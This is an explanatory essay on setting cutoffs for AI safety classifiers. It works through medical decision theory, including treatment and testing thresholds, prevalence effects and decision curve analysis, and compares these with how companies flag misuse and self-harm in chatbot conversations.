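# Clinical treatment threshold models as a guide to setting AI safety classifier cutoffs

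## What does a cutoff decide in an AI safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a program, usually a small AI model, that scores each message or conversation in a larger AI system for a particular danger, such as a user planning an attack or thinking about suicide. The company that runs the system picks a cutoff, and the classifier flags anything that scores at or above it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both run such classifiers. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether a test result is high enough to justify treatment, and medical researchers have developed a theory of how to make that choice.

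The problem is most acute for two kinds of detector. One is the misuse detector, which identifies people seeking help with weapons, cyberattacks or violence. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described classifiers, separate from the model, that cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes combining classifiers with other tools, such as blocklists and reasoning models, to find users who may be planning violence. Not all of these produce a score. A cutoff matters most for classifiers that output a probability of harm, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using to monitor for misuse.

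Anthropic's self-harm detector is a small model that scans active conversations on Claude.ai and flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. The company's published protocol for such conversations also includes users who want advice on helping someone else in distress. A "true case" for this detector is therefore a conversation in which a helpline might be useful to somebody, which is a much wider class than users at risk of suicide. This definition affects the error rate, because a helpline message shown to a novelist drafting a death scene counts as a correct flag under Anthropic's definition but as a false alarm under one limited to users at risk.

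### What can follow a flag

The mildest response is to show the user a message. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a separate detection system that displays a banner with helpline numbers. If the user dismisses the banner, it stays hidden for about two hours. Whether they follow up on it doesn't affect their account. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to people who don't need it than miss someone who does.

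A flag can also change the answer the user gets. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety*, safety filters may block the response outright when a detection model flags the content. When Fable 5 launched, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered flagged requests instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. For the later Opus 5 models, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that classifiers check every request, and that the type of classifier that fires determines how the fallback or block works. OpenAI does something similar for people in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

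In human review, trained staff at OpenAI read a flagged conversation along with its context and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. They may dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer investigation, or find that the user broke the rules. A flag at this stage works like a screening result that sends a patient for a second, more expensive test.

Some reviews end with a message to a third party. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional scheme in which an adult user names a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team then reviews the case and aims to finish within an hour. The contact receives a short notice, without a transcript, only if the reviewers agree. OpenAI admits that a notice may not reflect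 exactly what the person is going through. Parents who have linked a teenager's account can get similar alerts.

OpenAI also notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This decision is separate from flagging. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on suits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the alleged shooter, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is right, a lower classifier cutoff would not have changed the outcome, because people at the company already knew about the case.

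Last, the company can ban the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans in the second half of 2025. About 3% of appeals succeeded, but this doesn't measure the detectors' error rate. Appeals numbered under 4% of bans, so most wrongful bans could have gone unchallenged. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* also lists grounds for a ban that are unrelated to dangerous requests, such as opening an account from an unsupported location.

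These actions differ in how much they can harm a person who did nothing wrong. A banner takes a second to dismiss, while a police visit can do lasting damage. One score can feed several of these actions, and there is no reason for them to share a cutoff. *Predictor characteristics necessary for building a clinically useful risk prediction model* (2016), a simulation study built around the pregnancy complication preeclampsia, makes the same point about medical risk scores, noting that a benign intervention justifies a looser definition of "high risk" than one with side effects. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) describes a model that predicts which neurological patients in intensive care will die in hospital. Nearly 70% of the patients it classed as high risk survived to discharge, and the researchers warn against using their cutoff to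 limit treatment. The same flag might still be a good reason to check on a patient more often.

### Scores, cutoffs and the two errors

A classifier's decision about a conversation has four possible outcomes. The classifier can flag a harmful conversation (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can also flag a harmless conversation (a false positive, or false alarm) or not flag it (a true negative).

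Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate. Both measures take a conversation's true status as given, but a reviewer starts with the flag and wants to know whether it is correct. The two predictive values address that question. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged items that are not cases. Engineers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". The predictive values depend heavily on prevalence, the share of true cases among everything the classifier processes.

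Moving the cutoff trades one error for the other. AI companies seldom publish what their classifiers do at a range of cutoffs, but clinical papers often do. *Development and validation of a prediction model based on a nomogram* (2025) presents a points score for tuberculous pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs that tuberculosis causes. These are its results at four of the cutoffs, for the patients on whom the researchers built the score:

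| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 88.4% | 81.5% | 54.3% | 96.6% | 82.9% |
| 16 points | 86.0% | 86.1% | 60.7% | 96.1% | 86.1% |
| 18 points | 79.1% | 89.3% | 64.8% | 94.5% | 87.3% |
| 19 points | 79.1% | 90.5% | 67.3% | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The figures imply that about a fifth of these patients had tuberculosis, or 200 in every 1,000. Among 1,000 patients, a cutoff of 14 points finds 177 of the 200 cases and raises 148 false alarms, while a cutoff of 19 finds 158 and raises 76. The higher cutoff therefore avoids 72 false alarms but misses 19 more people with tuberculosis, which is roughly four false alarms avoided for each additional missed case.

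Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the score classifies correctly, doesn't show whether that trade is a good one. It rises steadily with the cutoff, because four in five patients do not have the disease and leaving each of them untreated counts as a success. The most accurate cutoff is also one of the two that miss the most cases. The table rules out a cutoff of 18 points, at least in these patients, because 19 finds as many cases with fewer false alarms. To choose between 14 and 19, someone has to judge how bad a missed case of tuberculosis is compared with a needless treatment.

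In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately has its cybersecurity classifiers fire on some requests that are probably benign. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting more blocked benign requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

Improving a classifier and moving its cutoff are different changes, though they can look the same to users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August 2026 an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic illustrates the change as a boundary that moves to let more benign requests through, but the company made the change by rewriting the rules that define the classifier's task and retraining the classifier on new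 data. If it had only raised the cutoff, it would have expected to miss more of the dangerous requests too. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once, but the company still has to choose a cutoff for the new classifier.

A high overall score for a classifier also doesn't determine where to set the cutoff. Researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (2023) tested a classifier on text messages between clients and crisis counselors and reported an AUC of 0.90, which it describes as excellent. At the cutoff used, the classifier missed 38% of the higher-risk encounters and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. A lower cutoff would have caught more of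 the higher-risk encounters and produced more false alarms, without changing the AUC.

Missed cases are also hard to count, since nobody reads most of the unflagged conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports an attempt to count them for Ash, a mental health chatbot. A second AI model checked a sample of 20,000 real sessions for signs of suicidal thinking or self-injury, and clinicians then reviewed sessions that it had flagged and the safety classifier had not. The clinicians confirmed 80 missed sessions, and in 77 of those the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. The 80 is a minimum, because clinicians did not review cases that both systems missed.

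### When true cases are rare

The tuberculosis score had an easy job in one respect, in that a fifth of the patients were ill. Suppose instead that a condition affects 1 person in 10,000, and that a test for it has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which is far better than any classifier described above. Give the test to a million people:

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
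| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test finds 99 of the 100 cases. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which comes to 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 flags are right, so the positive predictive value is just under 1%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

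With prevalence this low, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Among the tuberculosis patients, 96% of the same test's flags would be correct. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the test would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half its flags to be correct. Overall accuracy is again misleading, because the test is 99% accurate but a test that flagged nobody would be 99.99% accurate.

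OpenAI made this comparison itself in October 2025, in a footnote to its figures on users in distress. It likened its detection problem to testing for a rare disease with the same prevalence of one in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. The prevalence is plausible, since OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts these rare cases with hundreds of millions of safe interactions, in which the company wants to avoid overreacting.

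Even with a positive predictive value of 1%, a flag carries a lot of information, because it raises the probability that a person has the condition about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to nearly 1%. Whether 1% is enough depends on what the flag triggers, even when the classifier and its accuracy stay the same. If the flag brings up a helpline banner, about 102 people see it, of whom one needs it, and most people would probably consider that well worthwhile. If the flag goes to human reviewers, they read 102 conversations to find one real case, which is tedious but may be worth the money. If it led straight to a ban or a call to the police, the company would punish or expose about a hundred innocent people for each correct flag.

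A classifier's accuracy figures aren't enough to set the right cutoff, because they leave out how much good it does to act on a true case and how much harm it does to act on a false one. In medicine, doctors can weigh that benefit against that harm to derive a treatment threshold, the probability of the condition above which acting does more good than harm. It is unclear how much of this method applies to chatbots. A classifier's score may not be a probability, users can reword a request once they learn what triggers a flag, and a false alarm often harms someone other than the person a correct flag protects.

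## At what probability should a doctor treat, test or wait?

In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a formula for the treatment threshold in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It was meant for a doctor who has no more tests to run, still isn't sure whether the patient has the disease, and has to decide whether to treat. In 1980 they addressed the harder case in which the doctor could order one more test first. Both papers use school algebra, and most of the difficulty is in finding the numbers to put into it.

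### The treatment threshold

The patient either has the disease or doesn't, and the doctor either treats or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each gets a utility, a number for how well things turn out for the patient. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, label them as follows:

| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
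| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Do not treat | U3 | U4 |

The benefit B is what a sick patient gains from treatment, U1 − U3. The harm H is what a healthy patient loses by it, U4 − U2. If p is the probability that this patient is sick, the average results of the two choices are:

treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when this is above zero, which means:

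p × B > (1 − p) × H

p > H / (B + H), which equals 1 / (1 + B/H)

The right-hand side of the last line is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so both can be measured in any common unit. If the benefit to a sick patient (B) is nine times the harm to a healthy one (H), the threshold is 10%. If a doctor treats ten patients who each have a 10% chance of being ill, on average one gains 9 units and nine lose 1 unit each, so the group breaks even. The threshold is 50% when B and H are equal, and 1% when B is 99 times H.

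In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) works through an example that counts only short-term deaths. The patient may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and block an artery in the lungs. Habbema estimates that 10% of patients with an untreated clot die, against 2% of those who take anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting. The drugs can also cause fatal bleeding, which kills 1% of the people who take them without having a clot. B is therefore 8 percentage points, H is 1 point, and the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. Treatment cuts the risk of death from 2% to 1.2% for a patient with a 20% chance of a clot, but raises it from 0.5% to 1.05% for a patient with a 5% chance.

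These estimates are rough, and Habbema checks how much that matters. If B is between 5 and 15 times H, the threshold lies between 1 in 16 and 1 in 6. A doctor who puts the chance of a clot at 3% or at 40% can act without a more precise ratio. The decision is hard only for patients whose chance of a clot falls within that range, and for them the doctor has good reason to consider more than short-term mortality.

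B is easy to get wrong because the cost of the treatment has to be subtracted from it. *Dichotomous tests* (2018), a draft textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, uses the example of an antiviral drug that costs $60 and shortens influenza by about a day, which the chapter values at $160. Giving the drug to someone without influenza wastes $60, so H is 60. A patient with influenza pays for the drug too, so B is 160 minus 60, or 100, and the threshold is 60/(60 + 100), or 37.5%. A doctor who used the full $160 as B would get a threshold of 27% and treat too many people.

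B also measures how much treatment changes the outcome, which is different from how bad the disease is. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example with a loss of 95 for a disease that goes undetected, 15 for one that doctors detect and treat, 5 for a needless intervention and 0 for correctly leaving someone alone. B is 80, H is 5, and the threshold is just under 6%. If treatment hardly worked and the loss for a treated case were 90 instead of 15, B would fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to 50%, even though the untreated disease would be just as deadly.

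Doctors make this trade by intuition all the time. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it isn't very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where doctors want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. A change in H should also change how many people get treated. Edgell, McCabe and LaJoie, in *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making*, give the example of endoscopic gallbladder removal, which worked as well as the old operation, caused fewer complications and kept patients in hospital for less time. It didn't bring the expected savings, because surgeons performed more operations. The formula predicts this increase, since a safer treatment has a lower threshold and more patients lie above it.

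The action can be something other than treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the broader term "decision threshold" to cover choices such as referring a patient to a better-equipped hospital or telling someone that they have an untreatable disease. The formula is the same for any action with a B and an H, so it is at least a candidate for deciding when to show a helpline banner or suspend an account.

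### Where prevalence and test accuracy come in

The threshold, H / (B + H), depends only on B and H. Prevalence and test accuracy affect p, the probability for a particular patient, which the doctor compares with the threshold. One patient may reach 12% because the disease is common where they live, and another because a good test came back positive for a rare disease. If B and H are the same for both, the doctor should treat both.

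It is different for a cutoff on a raw test result, such as the level of an enzyme in the blood. On the day that Pauker and Kassirer's first paper appeared, the same journal published an article by McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) on how to choose such cutoffs, depending on whether the physician cares about health costs, financial costs or the information in the test. National Academies Press' *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives a rule for the health version. A result has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. The best cutoff is the score whose likelihood ratio equals:

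(1 − prevalence) / prevalence × H/B

The cutoff on the raw test result has to change with prevalence to keep the probability of disease at the cutoff fixed. If B/H is again 9, that probability is 10%. When the disease affects 1% of patients, the doctor should act on results that are at least 11 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. When it affects 1 person in 10,000, the results have to be over 1,100 times as common. At a prevalence of 20%, the required ratio is below 1, so the doctor should treat even some patients whose results point mildly away from the disease.

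A positive result from the 99% accurate test in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 99. For a condition this rare, acting on that result alone makes sense only if B is more than about 100 times H.

### When the doctor can order another test

The doctor often has a third option, which is to test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer divide the probability of disease into three zones. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

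Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, reaches both thresholds by counting losses. A correct decision costs nothing, a missed case costs B, and a needless treatment costs H. (UCSF notes that "regret" is the stricter name for such a loss, though theories of anticipated regret go further and can move the threshold itself.) The test has a harm of its own, R, which covers pain, complications, money and anything else it costs the patient. Everyone who takes the test bears R, whatever the result. If Se is the test's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, the expected losses are:

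do nothing: p × B

treat at once: (1 − p) × H

test and follow the result: p × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H + R

The third line adds up the cases that the test misses, the healthy people it wrongly sends for treatment, and the harm of testing. At the testing threshold, doing nothing and testing lose equally:

p × B = p × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H + R

Moving every term that contains p to the left gives:

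p × [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B] = (1 − Sp) × H + R

testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × H + R] / [(1 − Sp) × H + Se × B]

At the test-treatment threshold, testing and treating at once lose equally, and the same steps give:

(1 − p) × H = p × (1 − Se) × B + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H + R

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × H − R] / [Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B]

Suppose that H is 1, B is 9, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, and the test does a tenth as much harm as a needless treatment, so R is 0.1. The testing threshold is 0.2/8.2, or about 2.4%. The test-treatment threshold is 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. Here are the expected losses for four patients:

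| Probability of disease | Do nothing | Treat at once | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.21 | Do nothing |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.28 | Test |
| 30% | 2.70 | 0.70 | 0.44 | Test |
| 60% | 5.40 | 0.40 | 0.68 | Treat |

The second patient is exactly at the treatment threshold. Without a test, the doctor has no reason to prefer treating to not treating, and this is where a test helps most. The third patient is well above the threshold, and the doctor would treat if no test were available. But testing first is better, because a negative result would lower the probability from 30% to about 4.5% and spare the patient the treatment. After the test, the doctor still uses the 10% threshold to decide whether to treat.

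Both thresholds are simpler to calculate if the test is harmless. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review of how doctors decide about tuberculosis, derives them from the treatment threshold and the test's two likelihood ratios. The testing threshold is the starting probability of disease that a positive result would raise exactly to the treatment threshold. The test-treatment threshold is the starting probability that a negative result would lower exactly to the treatment threshold. Below the testing threshold or above the test-treatment threshold, neither result would change what the doctor does, so the test is not worth doing even if it is free.

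National Academies Press gives an example of such a wasted test. A man with typical angina (chest pain brought on by exertion) has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises this to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would begin medical treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat him whatever the result.

### What widens the middle zone

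A better or safer test is worth using on more people. This is what happens to the two thresholds when one feature of the test changes at a time, with B still 9 and H still 1:

| Test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9, R = 0.1 | 2.4% | 44% |
| Same accuracy, harmless (R = 0) | 1.2% | 50% |
| Same accuracy, more harmful (R = 0.5) | 7.3% | 22% |
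| Sensitivity raised to 0.99 | 2.2% | 81% |
| Specificity raised to 0.99 | 1.4% | 47% |
| Perfect accuracy, R = 0.1 | 1.1% | 90% |

Higher sensitivity nearly doubles the upper threshold but barely moves the lower one. A doctor who is already fairly sure of the disease skips the test for fear that a negative result will be wrong, and a more sensitive test gives fewer false negatives. Specificity mostly affects the lower threshold, because when the disease is improbable, the main worry is a false positive.

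If the test is harmful enough, the zone disappears. The two thresholds meet at the treatment threshold when R reaches B × H / (B + H) × (Se + Sp − 1), which is 0.72 in this example. If R is higher, nobody should have the test, and the doctor chooses only between treating and not treating.

Habbema's thrombosis patient could have venography, an X-ray of the veins that settles the diagnosis but, on Habbema's assumption, kills 0.2% of patients. With this test available, the single treatment threshold of 11% is replaced by two thresholds, so the doctor should wait if the probability of thrombosis is below 2.5%, test if it is between 2.5% and 80%, and treat without testing if it is higher. Testing is worth the risk over most of the probability scale because both mistakes it prevents, leaving a thrombosis untreated and treating a patient who doesn't have one, are deadlier than the test.

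In the influenza example, the stakes are lower and testing is worthwhile over a narrower range of probabilities. UCSF assumes that the test has a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 95% and a price of $10. On those assumptions, a doctor should test when the probability of influenza is between 17% and 57%. The range would be 4% to 70% if the same test were free, and 10% to 83% if it cost $10 but were perfectly accurate.

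The chapter draws two practical questions from this. The first is whether you would do the test if it were perfect. If not, its harm rules it out. Doctors don't perform lumbar punctures on feverish infants who look well, because the test would find something in so few of them. The second is whether you would do the test if it were free and painless. If not, its errors rule it out. Errors are one reason not to screen 30-year-old women with mammograms, because false positives would far outnumber real cancers.

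All this assumes the doctor knows how accurate the test is in the patients who get it. National Academies Press warns that a test may be less sensitive in early disease, when the probability is low, than in advanced disease. When one test follows another, the second may also perform differently in people the first has flagged. Researchers seldom check this, though it matters for any two-step procedure, including an AI classifier that passes the cases it flags to a second, more expensive model.

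### When the disease is the outcome

A treatment threshold is a probability of disease, so somebody has to define what counts as having the disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that doctors misapply the 1975 formula when the disease is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. After a first clot, patients take anticoagulants for some months. The doctor then has to decide whether to continue the treatment, knowing that the patient has had one clot but not whether another will form.

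They take their numbers from the EINSTEIN trial of rivaroxaban, an anticoagulant, in patients who had finished 6 or 12 months of treatment. Another clot occurred in 42 of 594 patients (7.1%) on placebo and 8 of 602 (1.3%) on rivaroxaban. The drug therefore prevented about 81% of the clots that would otherwise have occurred, which doctors call the relative risk reduction. It also added a 4.8% risk of bleeding.

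Suppose a patient considers a bleed as bad as a clot. H is then 4.8 points. The drug prevents 81% of a 7.1% risk, which is 5.8 points. This figure equals B + H, because B is the benefit left after subtracting the risk of bleeding, which someone who would otherwise have had a clot also faces. The 1975 formula therefore gives a threshold of 4.8/5.8, or 83%. A doctor who took this as the risk of another clot at which to continue the drug would stop it for practically everyone, which no guideline recommends.

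The calculation counts the clots twice. The 7.1% risk of a clot has already gone into the formula, as part of the benefit. When the doctor compares the answer with the patient's risk of a clot, the same risk comes in again as the probability of disease. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the disease as certain. Everyone in the trial has the underlying condition, a tendency to form clots, and what varies from one patient to another is M, the risk of the outcome without treatment. The drug prevents M × RRR clots, where RRR is the relative risk reduction, and it causes H bleeds. It is worth taking when:

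M > H / RRR

This comes to 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. The average patient on placebo had a risk of 7.1%, which is slightly above this, so the average patient should continue.

The two answers are consistent. For someone whose probability of having the clotting tendency is p, the drug does more good than harm when p × M × RRR is greater than H. If M is 7.1%, p has to exceed 83%, and if p is 100%, M has to exceed 5.9%. The error comes from calculating the 83% threshold for p and then comparing it with M.

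Patients differ in how bad they consider a bleed relative to a clot, and the formula can account for this by multiplying H by that ratio. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite evidence that most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 extra bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the threshold is 0.3%. The paper presents these results as consistent with clinical guidelines, which class a 3% risk of recurrence as low, 15% as intermediate and 30% as high. That comparison is generous, because the guideline figures are risks over five years while the trial lasted 6 to 12 months, and only the 3% figure falls between 0.3% and 5.9%.

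Developers could make the same mistake with a self-harm classifier. If its score estimates the probability that a user is having suicidal thoughts now, the 1975 formula applies, and B is the benefit of intervening for a person with such thoughts. If the score instead estimates the probability that the user will later attempt suicide, it is already the risk of the outcome, so the cutoff should be the harm of the intervention divided by the share of attempts that the intervention prevents.

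### The thresholds doctors use

In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) tried to measure where doctors set these thresholds in practice. They showed 200 clinicians in the United States and Switzerland a series of written cases online, varied the probability of disease at random, and asked whether each clinician would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. From the answers, they worked out the probabilities at which clinicians switched from one choice to the next.

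One of the conditions was acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, as in a heart attack. American physicians began testing at a probability of 3.8% and Swiss physicians at 0.7%, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.107). Americans ruled the disease in at 76% and the Swiss at 58%, a gap much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). For influenza, the two groups differed more on when to start testing, with Americans starting at 4.5% and the Swiss at 32%. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the two healthcare systems may explain some of this. The cases on thrombosis and urinary infection gave no clear results, perhaps because they were poorly worded.

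The upper figure, which Ebell and colleagues call a treatment threshold, corresponds to the test-treatment threshold because these clinicians could order tests. That threshold can be high even when B is much larger than H. In the worked example, B is nine times H, and a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity has a middle zone from 1.2% to 82%. The ranges that Ebell and colleagues measured, 3.8% to 76% and 0.7% to 58%, look reasonable by comparison. The American figure of 76% would be alarming if it were a treatment threshold in Pauker and Kassirer's sense, since it would mean that physicians consider a needless treatment about three times as bad as an untreated heart attack.

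The lower figures also fit a theoretical calculation. *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a testing threshold for acute coronary syndrome in emergency patients. The result, 2.0%, lies between the Swiss and American results. Studies put the 30-day risk of the syndrome at 0.5% to 3.1% for patients whom a chest pain unit has checked and cleared, so the threshold is about the risk that hospitals already accept when they send people home.

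Threshold estimates for influenza are less consistent. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, clinicians who judged written cases had a testing threshold of 23.7%, about five times the American figure from Ebell and colleagues. Their upper threshold was 62.8%. Within the study, though, the thresholds changed little after clinicians saw a home test result, to 26.3% and 59.4%. This fits the theory, in which new evidence about a patient should change the doctor's estimate of p but leave the threshold roughly the same.

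Some of the scatter comes from measurement, because an experimenter has to assign a probability to each written case and may get it wrong. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, a study of general practitioners, took its probabilities from research in hospitals, where disease is more common than in a family practice. The study acknowledges that the resulting testing thresholds are doubtless too high. For appendicitis, even patients with almost no points on the standard score were assigned a probability of nearly 40%. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* finds no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, despite several attempts. The thresholds inferred from doctors' habits vary too widely to supply a single ready-made number.

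### The model's assumptions

Pauker and Kassirer's method simplifies clinical decisions. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list the premises of the 1975 paper: the patient either has a particular illness or does not, an effective treatment exists, and the doctor must decide whether to give it without being certain of the diagnosis. Six further assumptions matter when applying the method elsewhere.

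The first is that p is a real probability. About one in ten of the patients to whom a doctor gives a 10% chance of disease must turn out to have it. Suppose that only 2% do, that B/H is 9, and that treating one healthy patient does one unit of harm. A doctor who treats 100 of these patients gains 18 units from the two who are sick and loses 98 from the rest, but believes that the gains and losses are equal. Gouvernet and colleagues observe that people grasp probabilities poorly, and National Academies Press calls the usual way of assigning them "largely guesswork". Doctors judge by how closely a patient resembles a typical case, or by how easily similar cases come to mind, and both can mislead them.

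The doctor must also know B and H and measure them on one scale. This is easy when every outcome is a death, as in Habbema's example, but hard when pain, money and lost privacy are all involved. UCSF presents its formulas as a way to understand the reasoning, and explicitly not for use at the bedside. B can also differ from person to person, so Edgell and colleagues let the threshold depend on how badly the symptoms affect each patient. Suppose a treatment does 0.05 of harm to every patient on a scale from 0 to 1 and, before that harm is subtracted, brings anyone who has the disease up to 0.95. The threshold is then 10% for a patient whose current state is 0.45 and 50% for one who is already at 0.85.

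Next, the doctor has to know what the treatment does. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, point out that the original method deals only with the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and they extend it to treatments that sometimes fail. If the benefit in the worked example were half as large, the treatment threshold would rise from 10% to 18%. Trials can estimate a drug's effect, but only as an average over a group. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that nobody can know the effect on an individual patient in advance.

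A fourth assumption is that the probability of disease doesn't depend on the threshold. This is so natural in medicine that writers rarely mention it. A blood clot doesn't dissolve, or start to look like another condition, because a hospital has decided to treat at 8% instead of 11%. The doctor can therefore work out p first and then choose the threshold, without checking whether the choice has changed p.

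The method also treats each case as a single decision. Doctors can reassess a patient later, and National Academies Press lists watching the patient's progress alongside testing as a way to get more information. The threshold may have changed by then, because withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out. The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated decisions about one person. If a check has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent, a healthy person who goes through it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. An H that is tolerable for one decision may therefore be too high over the whole series.

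Finally, B and H fall on the same person. The four utilities describe possible outcomes for one patient, who doesn't yet know which will happen. At a probability above 10%, that patient has a selfish reason to risk needless treatment, because accepting the risk gives them a chance at the benefit. Gouvernet and colleagues remark that people accept this kind of averaging more readily for public health programs than for decisions about individuals. The formula still gives a threshold when one person bears the harm and another gets the benefit, but the person harmed hasn't accepted the risk in exchange for their own chance at the benefit.

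## How does decision curve analysis judge a classifier at a given cutoff?

A treatment threshold helps a doctor decide whether to treat a patient whose probability of disease is known. A hospital must also decide whether to use a particular test or risk model at all, just as an AI company must decide whether to use a classifier. The usual method for this in medicine is decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They applied it to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, two glands behind the bladder.

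Before decision curve analysis, researchers had two ways to evaluate a prediction model. They could calculate its accuracy, which is easy but ignores what happens to patients as a result of using the model. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a new test with 10% more specificity and 5% less sensitivity than the old one. Accuracy measures can't settle which test a hospital should prefer. Researchers could also do a full decision analysis, which puts a value on every outcome. But this needs data on costs, harms and patients' preferences, and a typical study of a prediction model records only the model's prediction for each patient and whether the patient turned out to have the disease.

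Vickers and Elkin avoided this by using the treatment threshold formula in reverse, to work out the ratio of benefit to harm from the threshold. If a doctor would treat at a 10% chance of disease but not below it, the doctor must think that the benefit B is nine times the harm H. The calculation therefore needs no information about values beyond the threshold. Where doctors disagree about the threshold, researchers can repeat the calculation for a range of thresholds.

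### Net benefit

Suppose that a classifier sees n patients and produces TP true positives and FP false positives. Acting on its flags gains B for each true positive and loses H for each false positive. Compared with treating nobody, the average gain per patient is:

(TP × B − FP × H) / n

Dividing by B makes one true positive the unit of measurement. The threshold, written pt, is H / (B + H), so H/B equals pt / (1 − pt), the odds at the threshold. This gives:

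net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × pt / (1 − pt)

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace the first of these two expressions to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who published it in 1884.

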